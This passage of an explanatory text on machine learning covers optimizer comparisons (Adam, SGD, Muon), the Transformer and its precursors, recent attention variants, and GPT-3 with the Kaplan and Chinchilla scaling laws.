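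The most consistent pattern was that, with a fixed number of training examples, SGD tended to perform better with small batches and Adam with large ones. The switch came at much larger batches for images than for text, regardless of architecture. This helps explain why SGD did well on image networks with batches of a few hundred pictures, while Adam became standard for language models with batches of millions of tokens. Larger batches make gradient estimates less noisy but leave fewer training steps, and theory suggests that methods like Adam gain more from this reduction in noise than SGD does. The comparison slightly disadvantages Adam at the smallest batch sizes, because the main experiments kept β₁ and β₂ equal, and tuning them separately brought Adam closer to SGD.

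The gap between Adam and plain gradient descent also depends on how often training repeats the data. Image networks usually pass over their training set many times, and the gap shrinks as the loss approaches zero. Language models typically see most of their text once, and training ends with the loss still far from zero, so Adam's early lead can persist to the end.

*Why Adam Can Beat SGD* (Jin, Liang and Zou, 2026) shows mathematically that dividing by √v can protect Adam against unlucky gradients. It compares bounds on the average squared gradient that hold in all but a fraction δ of runs. Adam's bound grows in proportion to 1/√δ, while SGD's must grow at least in proportion to 1/δ. If δ is one in 10,000, these factors are 100 and 10,000. The theorem covers any sufficiently smooth loss, so it doesn't explain why text and images differ.

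### Muon and the retuned baseline

The most prominent alternative to Adam is Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Muon treats a matrix of weights as a whole rather than as a list of separate numbers, as Adam does. Any matrix update is a combination of perpendicular directions, each with its own strength. Muon averages recent gradients, then uses a few rounds of matrix multiplication to bring all the strengths close to 1. If an update has strengths of 10 and 0.1, both end up near 1, much as Adam's first step moves parameters with very different derivatives by the same amount. Muon keeps one running average where Adam keeps two, so it needs half as much extra memory for these matrices.

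Moonshot AI trained its open-weight model Kimi K2 with MuonClip, a variant of the Muon optimizer. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a notable exception, since other large models still used AdamW. Developers who adopt Muon usually still use AdamW for the token embedding table and the final output layer.

Papers had often claimed that new optimizers, including Muon, train language models twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues suspected that these comparisons used poor settings for AdamW. Several papers had copied their settings from GPT-3, and changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters.

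They therefore tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They defined the speed-up as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer used. The best optimizers all worked on whole matrices, but their speed-up over AdamW shrank as the models grew.

| Parameters | Largest speed-up over tuned AdamW |
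|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 1.4 times |
| 0.3 to 0.5 billion | About 1.3 times |
| 1.2 billion | About 1.1 times |

At the largest size, Muon's lower loss did not improve its results on ten language tests, where it averaged 66.98 and AdamW averaged 67.15. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from their results and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters if each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. This prediction needed checking because they tested nothing larger than 1.2 billion parameters.

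A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), again found a gain of about 10% for ordinary Muon with weight decay at 1.2 billion parameters. A variant called MuonH, which replaces weight decay by holding the overall size of weight matrices fixed, gained 20% to 30%, and its lead grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, MuonH finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. However, the researchers chose the settings for both 8-billion-parameter runs by hand, the kind of comparison that had misled earlier researchers. Fixing the size of weight matrices also improved Adam, so not all of MuonH's gain comes from Muon.

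Smaller studies also favour Muon when both optimizers use the same data. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), Muon's loss was 0.03 to 0.20 lower in 60-million-parameter models. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports that Muon had the higher average score in five of six fine-tuning comparisons on existing models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

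Muon's matrix multiplications add work to every step, so training on less data does not always take less time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 paired runs with equal data. Measured by training time, Muon still led on images, but AdamW led on language. The standard Muon code took more than half of the training time in these small models. Wen and colleagues note that a good implementation can keep the extra work below 10%, so AdamW may not keep this lead in large, well-optimized runs.

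### Essential or a good default?

Adam is a good default but not essential. Kaiming He and colleagues trained their ResNets without it, and Moonshot trained most of Kimi K2's weights with a variant of Muon. SGD can also match Adam on language models if the batches are small enough, but developers of the largest models need large batches to keep thousands of processors busy.

With large batches, evening out step sizes across parameters seems to matter more than Adam's exact formula. Wen and colleagues also tested Lion, which keeps one running average and uses only the sign of each update, so every parameter moves by the same amount apart from weight decay. Lion needed at most about 5% more data than AdamW and sometimes did slightly better.

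AdamW's remaining advantage is that it is less sensitive to the choice of settings. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* reports that picking one setting at random from a fixed list for each optimizer gives an expected shortfall from the best result of 7.5% for AdamW and 13.7% for Muon. A laboratory that can run hundreds of trials may do better with Muon, but AdamW is the safer choice for a team that can run only one.

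## What did the Transformer change?

Vaswani and colleagues built a translation network without recurrence, so that training could process every position in a sentence at once. It relied on attention, which translation researchers had been adding to recurrent networks since 2014. The network translated better than earlier systems, in some cases with far less computation. Most language models in 2026 keep its overall structure, but developers have changed nearly every component, and many models now restrict or replace attention in most of their layers.

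### The trouble with recurrence

Each step of a recurrent network needs the state from the step before, so a 50-word sentence takes 50 steps, one after another. A graphics processor can do thousands of multiplications at once, but a single sentence gives it only one step's work at a time. Training on many sentences together helps, though "Attention Is All You Need" notes that memory limits how many long sequences fit in a batch.

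Recurrence also makes it hard to connect distant words, since the information and the gradient have to pass through every step between them. Two translation systems based on convolutions, ByteNet and ConvS2S, already processed all positions in parallel, but the number of operations needed to relate two words still grew with the distance between them. The growth was linear in ConvS2S and logarithmic in ByteNet, while in a Transformer the number is constant.

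### Attention before the Transformer

In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le used one LSTM to turn an English sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and a second LSTM to turn that list into French. Their system scored 34.8 on BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with human translations. Reversing the order of the English input words markedly improved the results, because it brought the beginnings of the two sentences closer together.

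Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed length was a bottleneck, since a long sentence had to fit into the same space as a short one. Their encoder kept a separate list of numbers, hⱼ, for every source word. Before the decoder produced each French word, a small network scored every hⱼ against the decoder's current state. A softmax turned the scores into weights, and the decoder received the weighted average:

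cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight on source word j when the decoder produces word i. Every step is differentiable, so backpropagation can train the scoring network with the rest of the model, without labels showing which words correspond. When translating "European Economic Area", the model put most weight on "Area" as it produced "zone", then moved back to "Economic" and "European".

For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.82 to 26.75. A model with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, higher than the 50-word model without attention. Moses, a conventional system that translated phrase by phrase, still scored highest on the whole test set, at 33.30. On sentences without unknown words, the best attention model scored 36.15 and Moses 35.63.

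In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) gained 5.0 BLEU points over systems without attention by using local attention, which considers only some of the source words at a time. Other researchers applied attention within a single text, where each word draws on the words around it. This method, called self-attention, had worked for reading comprehension and summarization by 2017. Vaswani and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to build a sequence-to-sequence model on self-attention alone, with no recurrence or convolution.

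### Scaled dot-product attention

Three learned matrices convert the numbers at each position into a query, a key and a value. A position's query determines which positions it draws on, its key determines which queries it matches, and its value is the information it supplies. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the operation is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

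The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of positions, the dot product of one position's query with the other's key. The formula divides the scores by the square root of dₖ, the number of entries in a key. The softmax then turns each row of scores into weights that sum to 1, and multiplying by V gives each position a weighted average of the value vectors.

Suppose there are two tokens and dₖ is 4. The query is (1, 1, 0, 0), and the keys are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The raw scores are 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 = 2 gives 1 and 0. The softmax gives the first token a weight of e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.73 and the second 0.27. If the values are (10, 0) and (0, 10), the output is (7.3, 2.7).

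Dividing by √dₖ matters more for longer keys. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of dₖ. The 2017 model used dₖ = 64, so scores of around 8 would be typical. The softmax turns scores of 8 and 0 into weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003, and its gradient there is nearly zero. Dividing by √64 reduces the scores to 1 and 0.

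No term in the attention formula depends on the output for the previous position, so a program can compute all positions with a few large matrix multiplications. In the decoder, a position must not use later words, because the model is learning to predict them. The program sets the scores for those words to minus infinity, and the softmax then gives them a weight of 0. With this masking, the model can train on every word of a known translation at once. It still generates a new translation one token at a time.

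### The rest of the model

A weighted average can blur information from different words. Vaswani and colleagues therefore split each layer's attention into eight heads, each with its own smaller queries, keys and values. The model joins the eight results and mixes them with another matrix. Each head handles 64 numbers instead of 512, so eight heads need about as much computation as one full-sized head. In one example sentence, two heads concentrated their weights for the word "its" on very few words, apparently identifying what "its" referred to.

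Attention by itself ignores word order, so "man" would get the same output in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". The Transformer therefore adds a pattern of sines and cosines to the numbers representing each token, with a different pattern for each position.

The feed-forward block works as in Karpathy's program, but expands 512 numbers to 2,048 instead of 16 to 64. It has about 2.1 million weights, twice as many as the attention block. The encoder, which reads the source sentence, has six layers, each made of one attention block and one feed-forward block. The decoder also has six layers, each with an extra attention block that takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder, much as in Bahdanau's model.

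Layer normalization follows each block's residual connection and gives the numbers at each position a standard average and spread. Vaswani and colleagues used Adam with β₂ set to 0.98. They raised the learning rate steadily for 4,000 steps, to about 0.0007 in the smaller model, and then lowered it gradually.

The Transformer's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs for long texts. Self-attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, so doubling the length quadruples the number of scores, and a million tokens give a trillion. For n tokens, each represented by d numbers, the computation in a self-attention layer grows as n² × d, while in a recurrent layer it grows as n × d². With d = 512, a self-attention layer needs about a tenth as much computation as a recurrent layer for a 50-token sentence, but ten times as much for 5,120 tokens.

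### The translation experiments

The training data consisted of 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and 36 million English-French pairs. The base model, with 65 million parameters, trained for 12 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 processors. The big model, with 213 million parameters, took 3.5 days. The table compares both models with earlier systems. GNMT is Google's recurrent system, and an ensemble combines the predictions of several models.

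| System | German BLEU | French BLEU | FLOPs, German | FLOPs, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

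The German results are more convincing than the French ones. In German, the base model beat the best ensemble with about a twenty-third of the compute, and the big model beat that ensemble by two points. In French, the base model did worse than every earlier system in the table. The big model's French score is uncertain, because the paper's abstract and results table give 41.8 while its text gives 41.0. The lower figure would still beat every earlier single model, but not the ConvS2S ensemble. The compute figures are rough, because they come from multiplying training time by an assumed speed for each type of processor.

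Vaswani and colleagues also changed parts of the base model one at a time and tested each version's English-German translation on a separate set of sentences. The unchanged model scored 25.8.

| Change | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One head instead of eight | 24.9 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 |
| Keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 |
| Two layers instead of six | 23.7 |
| Half-size feed-forward blocks | 25.4 |
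| No dropout (randomly setting numbers to zero during training) | 24.6 |
| Learned positions instead of sines and cosines | 25.7 |

Depth mattered most in these tests, and the choice of positional encoding made almost no difference. None of the tests removed the residual connections, replaced Adam or put recurrence back, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from attention itself. Measuring that requires a direct comparison with LSTMs.

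The only other task in the paper was parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical structure. After training on about 40,000 sentences, a four-layer Transformer scored 91.3 out of 100, compared with 91.7 for the best earlier parser in the same category. Vaswani and colleagues had done little tuning for this task, so the result was an early sign that the design was useful beyond translation.

"Attention Is All You Need" outlined plans to apply the Transformer to images, audio and video, and to restrict attention to nearby positions in long inputs. Other researchers have since done both. The plans did not include removing the encoder or pretraining on huge amounts of ordinary text, the changes that led to GPT-3. They also did not suggest a model on anything like the scale of GPT-3, which took nearly 14,000 times as much compute to train as the paper's big translation model.

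### Fast weight networks

Schmidhuber traces the Transformer to a method he published in 1991. *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* describes a pair of feed-forward networks, one slow and one fast. The slow network learns by gradient descent. At every time step, its outputs change the weights of the fast network, so those weights act as a short-term memory.

Schmidhuber's alternative gives the slow network one output for each of the fast network's input and output units, rather than one for each fast weight. The change to each weight is the product of the outputs for the two units it connects. To control a fast network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the slow network therefore needs 200 outputs instead of 10,000.

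Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, set out how this relates to attention. Leaving aside the scaling, attention at position i in a decoder computes

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

where the sum covers positions 1 to i and the weights αᵢⱼ come from applying a softmax to the scores kⱼ · qᵢ. Without the softmax, the scores themselves become the weights, and the query can move outside the sum:

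yᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ (kⱼ · qᵢ) = (Σⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ) qᵢ = Wᵢ qᵢ

The product vⱼkⱼᵀ is a matrix containing every entry of vⱼ multiplied by every entry of kⱼ. The program can build up W one token at a time:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ + vᵢ kᵢᵀ

This is a fast weight update. The slow network produces the keys and values, and their products change the weights W. The program no longer has to store the earlier keys and values, so as the text gets longer, its memory stays the same size and its computation grows only in proportion to the length.

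For example, if the key (1, 0) has the value 5 and the key (0, 1) has the value 3, then W is (5, 3). The query (1, 0) returns 5, which is also the sum of the two values weighted by their scores.

The match leaves out the softmax, which can pick one item out of many similar ones. This matters once the memory fills up. Adding the key (0.7, 0.7) with the value 2 changes W to (6.4, 4.4). The query (1, 0) now returns 6.4 instead of 5, because the new key partly overlaps with it. Multiplying the query by ten only multiplies the answer by ten. With a softmax, the query (10, 0) gives scores of 10, 0 and 7, weights of about 0.95, 0 and 0.05, and an answer of about 4.9, close to the original 5.

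Schlag and colleagues tested this limit with keys of 64 numbers. Linear attention began to make errors at about 60 stored pairs, while softmax attention began to have trouble only above 500. On English-German translation, a standard Transformer scored 27.7 BLEU and a linear one 26.8. On Wikipedia articles, the standard model had a perplexity of 29.6 and the linear one 33.0 (a perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words). The delta rule, which subtracts the old value stored under a key before writing the new one, reduced the linear model's perplexity to 31.5.

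The 1991 system differed from a Transformer in other ways. It had no separate query, because the fast network received the input directly, and in the experiments a logistic function kept the fast weights between 0 and 1. The experiments, run by the student Klaus Bergner, were also tiny. In one, the network had to switch on at the first B after an A in a stream of three kinds of event. The version with products learned this within 800 steps, using a fast network with three weights. In the other, the network had to remember which of three slots a car was parked in. A version with one output for each weight, rather than products, learned this within 6,000 steps.

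### Was it the first Transformer?

In *Munich 1991*, a June 2026 essay, Schmidhuber calls his fast weight network "the first kind of Transformer". For linear attention, the algebra supports his claim. His network also learned by gradient descent which patterns to store, whereas earlier associative memories stored patterns supplied by their designers. He was already writing about "internal spotlights of attention" in 1993. Vaswani and colleagues cited none of this work.

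On the other reading, "Transformer" means the whole 2017 design. In *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier (2026) credits Vaswani and colleagues with finding a combination of scaled attention, multiple heads, position information, normalization and a training recipe that suited the hardware. While accepting that linear attention dates from the early 1990s, akmaier rejects the idea that Transformers "were simply invented in 1991".

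The second reading fits the evidence better. The Transformer, which displaced the LSTM, used a softmax, and removing it made the results worse. Bahdanau's attention is a closer predecessor, since it has the softmax and the weighted average, and the 2017 paper cites it. Matching formulas are also weak evidence of when something was invented. Irie and Gershman (2025) point out in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that the same algebra connects two ways of writing the perceptron, a result Aizerman and colleagues published in 1964.

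### The standard block in 2026

Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* finds that language models from GPT-2 to DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 are surprisingly similar in structure. Most of the changes are inside the Transformer blocks.

The 2017 model computed LayerNorm(x + F(x)), where F is the block, so every layer rescaled the running total. Most current models normalize only the block's input, computing x + F(LayerNorm(x)). Raschka reports in *About LayerNorm Variants in the Original Transformer Paper* that this reduces problems with gradients but can make the representations in different layers too similar. Some recent models, such as Domyn Edge, normalize both before and after each block.

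Rotary position embeddings have largely replaced the sines and cosines that the 2017 model added to its input. They rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. If the angle is 10° per token, a query at position 7 turns by 70° and a key at position 5 by 50°. Their dot product depends on the 20° difference, so it reflects the distance between the tokens rather than their absolute positions.

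The feed-forward block usually has a gate as well. In the popular version, SwiGLU, two layers process the same input in parallel and the block multiplies their outputs, so a number close to 0 from one layer blocks the corresponding number from the other.

Mixture of experts is a larger change. It replaces the single feed-forward block with many, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses 16 per token, plus two that are always active. Each token uses 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, or 3.7%. The model can therefore store much more without a matching rise in computation. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the Transformer paper, had applied the idea to recurrent networks with Geoffrey Hinton and others earlier in 2017, and their system is the mixture of experts in the translation table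 above. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 23 designs for October and November 2026, of which 18 use mixture of experts.

Most language models have dropped the encoder, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that brings back a form of it. Its first 20 layers act as an encoder and its last 20 as a decoder, and most of the prompt's tokens skip the full decoder computation. The model uses 8 billion active parameters to read a prompt token and 16 billion to generate a token. Unlike in the 2017 encoder, each token in this one draws only on itself and the tokens before it.

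### Replacing full attention

Attention over long texts takes a lot of memory as well as computation. During generation, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache. For one 33-billion-parameter coding model in Raschka's gallery, the cache takes 208 kilobytes per token, or 112 gigabytes at the model's maximum length of 524,288 tokens. It is this large even though the model uses grouped-query attention, in which its 56 query heads share only eight sets of keys and values.

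That coding model is one of only two among the 23 recent designs that still use full attention in every layer.

| Main method | Designs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding windows, with some full-attention layers | 10 | Marin's 535-billion-parameter model: 36 window layers, 12 full |
| Sparse or compressed attention | 6 | Mistral's trillion-parameter model: 72 sparse layers |
| Linear or recurrent layers, with some attention layers | 5 | Ling, 560 billion parameters: 63 linear layers, 9 attention |
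| Full attention throughout | 2 | The 33-billion-parameter coding model: 52 layers |

A sliding window limits each token's attention to recent tokens, often the last 256 to 2,048. Sparse attention can reach further back. A small indexer scores the earlier tokens with little computation, and the attention layer then uses only the best matches. Mistral's model selects 2,048 tokens, about 0.2% of a million-token text. *DeepSeek-V4* combines sparse selection with compression of the keys and values.

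Linear layers bring back recurrence without its original drawback. Many of them are state-space models, which are recurrent layers with no activation function between steps. If the state at step t is hₜ = a × hₜ₋₁ + xₜ, where xₜ is the new input and h₀ is 0, then h₃ = a²x₁ + ax₂ + x₃, which a program can calculate without first finding h₁ and h₂. Training can therefore run in parallel. The best known are Mamba and its successors. Irie and Gershman show that Mamba-2 is a fast weight network with a fading memory:

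Wₜ = λₜ × Wₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

where λₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen3.5 uses, combines this fading with the delta rule. The 1991 method is thus more relevant to language models now than it was in 2017.

Ling's cache grows by only about 10 kilobytes per token, or 5.4 gigabytes for 524,288 tokens, even though Ling has 17 times as many parameters as the coding model. Part of the saving comes from a separate technique that compresses the keys and values in Ling's nine attention layers.

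The drawback is worse recall, because a fixed-size state can't hold every detail of a long text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) finds that linear layers do well on stored knowledge and very short contexts, but models need attention to retrieve information from more than a few hundred tokens back. Linear layers learn to do this so slowly that much longer training is unlikely to close the gap. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) gives the same reason for keeping a few full-attention layers.

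*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in hybrids, the linear layers encode which tokens are present and compute the query, which the softmax attention layers then use to retrieve the information. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 has three linear layers for each attention layer and Granite 4.0-H has nine, and it describes the long-context gains of such hybrids as mainly computational.

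Networks without attention have remained comparatively small. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) puts three families of them, Mamba, Hyena and RWKV, below 15 billion parameters, with little evidence that they can handle long texts. All 23 designs in the gallery keep some attention, though it need not be full attention. Kimi K3 had 69 linear-attention layers and 24 full-attention layers. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, keeps the linear layers and uses sparse attention in the other 24, according to Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (2026).

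## What did GPT-3 show?

Unlike the other four works, GPT-3 introduced almost no new mechanism. Brown and colleagues scaled up GPT-2 and tested what the larger model could do from a prompt alone. It could translate, answer trivia questions and add three-digit numbers. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind showed that a model of this size needed far more training text than GPT-3 had received. Researchers have argued over how much GPT-3 and models like it learn from the examples in a prompt.

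### From GPT to GPT-2

The first GPT, from 2018, was a Transformer decoder with 12 layers. OpenAI pretrained it to predict the next token, then fine-tuned it for each task. Google's BERT, from later that year, learned to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. It could therefore use the whole sentence as context, but it was less suited to writing new text. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), BERT's success set off a "gold rush" in which developers built ever larger language models.

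Fine-tuning GPT or BERT typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. Brown and colleagues objected that few tasks have that many, and that a large model can exploit accidental patterns in a narrow training set. People, by contrast, can often do a new language task after reading one instruction.

GPT-2 had attempted tasks without fine-tuning, mostly with poor results. It answered only 4% of questions correctly in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Language models then grew from about 100 million parameters in GPT to 17 billion in Microsoft's Turing-NLG in early 2020. Their loss had fallen smoothly with size, and the GPT-3 team suspected that in-context learning would improve the same way.

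### Checking the specification

GPT-3 represents each token with 12,288 numbers, a figure called its width, and has 96 layers. The attention block in each layer has four weight matrices, for the queries, the keys, the values and the final mixing, and each contains width × width numbers. The feed-forward block expands the width fourfold and then reduces it again, which takes two matrices four times as large. Each layer therefore has 4 + 8 = 12 times the width squared:

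12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 173.9 billion

The embedding tables for 50,257 tokens and 2,048 positions add about 0.6 billion parameters, bringing the total to 174.6 billion, which the paper rounds to 175 billion. At this size, training required about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs, which would take a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations per second roughly ten years.

About 60% of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The rest came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, two collections of books, and Wikipedia. The team sampled the better sources more often, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. To measure the effect of size, they also trained seven smaller models, starting at 125 million parameters, on the same number of tokens.

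### Prompts instead of fine-tuning

A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, such as "Translate English to French: cheese →". A one-shot prompt adds one worked example, such as "bread → pain". A few-shot prompt contains several examples, usually between 10 and 100, because the prompt and answer had to fit into 2,048 tokens. In each case the model continues the text, and the right continuation here is "fromage". On multiple-choice tests, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to each option.

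The table gives some of GPT-3's scores beside the best earlier ones. Most of the earlier systems had been fine-tuned for the task.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
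| CoQA (conversation about a text) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| RACE-h (high-school reading exams) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

On LAMBADA, examples can help by making clear that the answer is always the single word that ends the passage. Without them, a language model may continue with a longer phrase. Giving examples with a blank at the end raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points but lowered that of the smallest model by almost 20, so the smallest model could not make use of the examples. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 did better than a fine-tuned system that could look up passages in a database of 21 million documents.

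GPT-3's accuracy at arithmetic fell sharply as the numbers got longer. With examples in the prompt, it got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.2% of three-digit ones, about 25% of four-digit ones and about 10% of five-digit ones. It got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right. The 13-billion-parameter model solved only about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions, and less than 10% of the arithmetic problems of any other type.

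On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. A BERT model fine-tuned on 125,000 examples averaged 69.0, but the best fine-tuned system reached 89.0. In the paper's experiments, readers could tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Some results stayed close to chance. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, where guessing gives 50%. On the three rounds of ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, it scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2%, where guessing gives 33%. It restored fewer than 1 in 200 words that had been spelled backwards. Brown and colleagues suggested that tasks like WiC and ANLI are hard for GPT-3 because it processes text in one direction only, whereas comparing two sentences may require going back and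 forth between them. They did not test this by training a model like BERT at the same size.

### Test questions in the training data

When a model is trained on much of the web, its training text may include the questions used to test it. The GPT-3 team tried to prevent this by deleting training text that shared a run of 13 words with any test. A bug made the filter miss long documents such as books, and retraining would have cost too much. So the team flagged every test item that still overlapped with the training text, and scored the model again on the rest.

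On most tests, removing the questions flagged as overlapping with the training data hardly changed the score. On LAMBADA, 43% of the passages overlapped, but accuracy on the rest was 86.0%, against 86.4% overall. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the score fell by 3 points without the flagged questions. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, which suggested that those questions were easier, but the team could not prove this and marked the result with an asterisk. They also put an asterisk on the result for Winograd, a set of puzzles about pronouns. They left out five tests that were almost entirely in the training data, including four based on Wikipedia.

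The team's check for test questions in the training data was unusually open for its time, but matching runs of words can't catch a question that appears on the web in a different wording. Memorization is a less likely explanation for the arithmetic results. The team searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions from the test and found only 17, too few to explain an accuracy of 80%. The model's mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also looked like failed calculations.

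### The scaling laws behind the bet

GPT-3 was an expensive experiment, and OpenAI had a forecast of the result. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the token and position tables, and fitted formulas to their losses. When data is plentiful, the loss depends on the number of parameters, N:

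L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

When the model is large enough, it depends on the number of training tokens, D:

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the first loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. This small gain held across six orders of magnitude of model size. The proportions of the network mattered little. The loss of a wide network with 6 layers was within 3% of the loss of a narrow one with 48.

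Kaplan and colleagues also estimated the best way to use a given amount of compute, C, and concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." In their fit, the ideal number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the ideal number of tokens as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text.

Brown and colleagues followed this advice. Their 2.7-billion-parameter model took about as much compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, an improved version of BERT from 2019, but was seven times larger and trained on 300 billion tokens instead of 2 trillion. Across the GPT-3 family, the loss stayed close to the predicted curve over another hundredfold increase in compute.

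The formulas could not predict which tasks a model would be able to do, and the 2020 study warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability. GPT-3's jump in arithmetic between 13 and 175 billion parameters fits that description. The study also reported that its formulas would eventually contradict each other. At around three times GPT-3's compute, the compute formula predicted a lower loss than the amount of data should allow. The estimate of where this would happen could have been off by a factor of ten either way, but the contradiction was an early sign that the recipe used too little text.

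### Chinchilla's correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revisited the question at DeepMind with more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. One of their three methods was to fit a single formula for size and data together:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. For 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the second term is about 0.06 and the third about 0.25. These numbers are only a rough guide to GPT-3, which was trained on different text, but they show that limited data added more loss than limited size. Adding parameters without limit could have lowered the loss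 by at most about 0.06.

Hoffmann and colleagues minimized this formula for a fixed amount of compute, C = 6 × N × D. The ideal number of parameters grew as C^0.46, and their other two methods gave exponents of 0.49 and 0.50. Size and data should therefore grow about equally, so ten times the compute calls for roughly three times as many parameters and three times as many tokens. This came to about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. Two of the methods gave estimates of 3.7 to 4.3 trillion tokens for a 175-billion-parameter model, at least 12 times what OpenAI used, and the third gave 12 trillion.

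DeepMind tested the prediction against its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The new model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 60.0% |
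| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 67.6% |

Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. Some of the improvement may have come from other changes, since Chinchilla used AdamW instead of Adam and stored its weights more precisely during training. The comparison with GPT-3 is less controlled, because Chinchilla was trained with nearly twice as much compute and on different data, but it does show that a model with 40% of GPT-3's parameters could easily outperform it.

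The 2020 study reached a different answer partly because of its training schedule. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces the loss. Kaplan's group used the same schedule length for all their models, so a loss measured partway through was higher than it would have been in a run planned to stop there. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes most of the disagreement to the group's use of small models and to their leaving the token table out of parameter counts. In one of the smallest networks, with two layers and a width of 128, that table holds about 16 times as many parameters as the layers do, while in GPT-3 it adds less than 1%.

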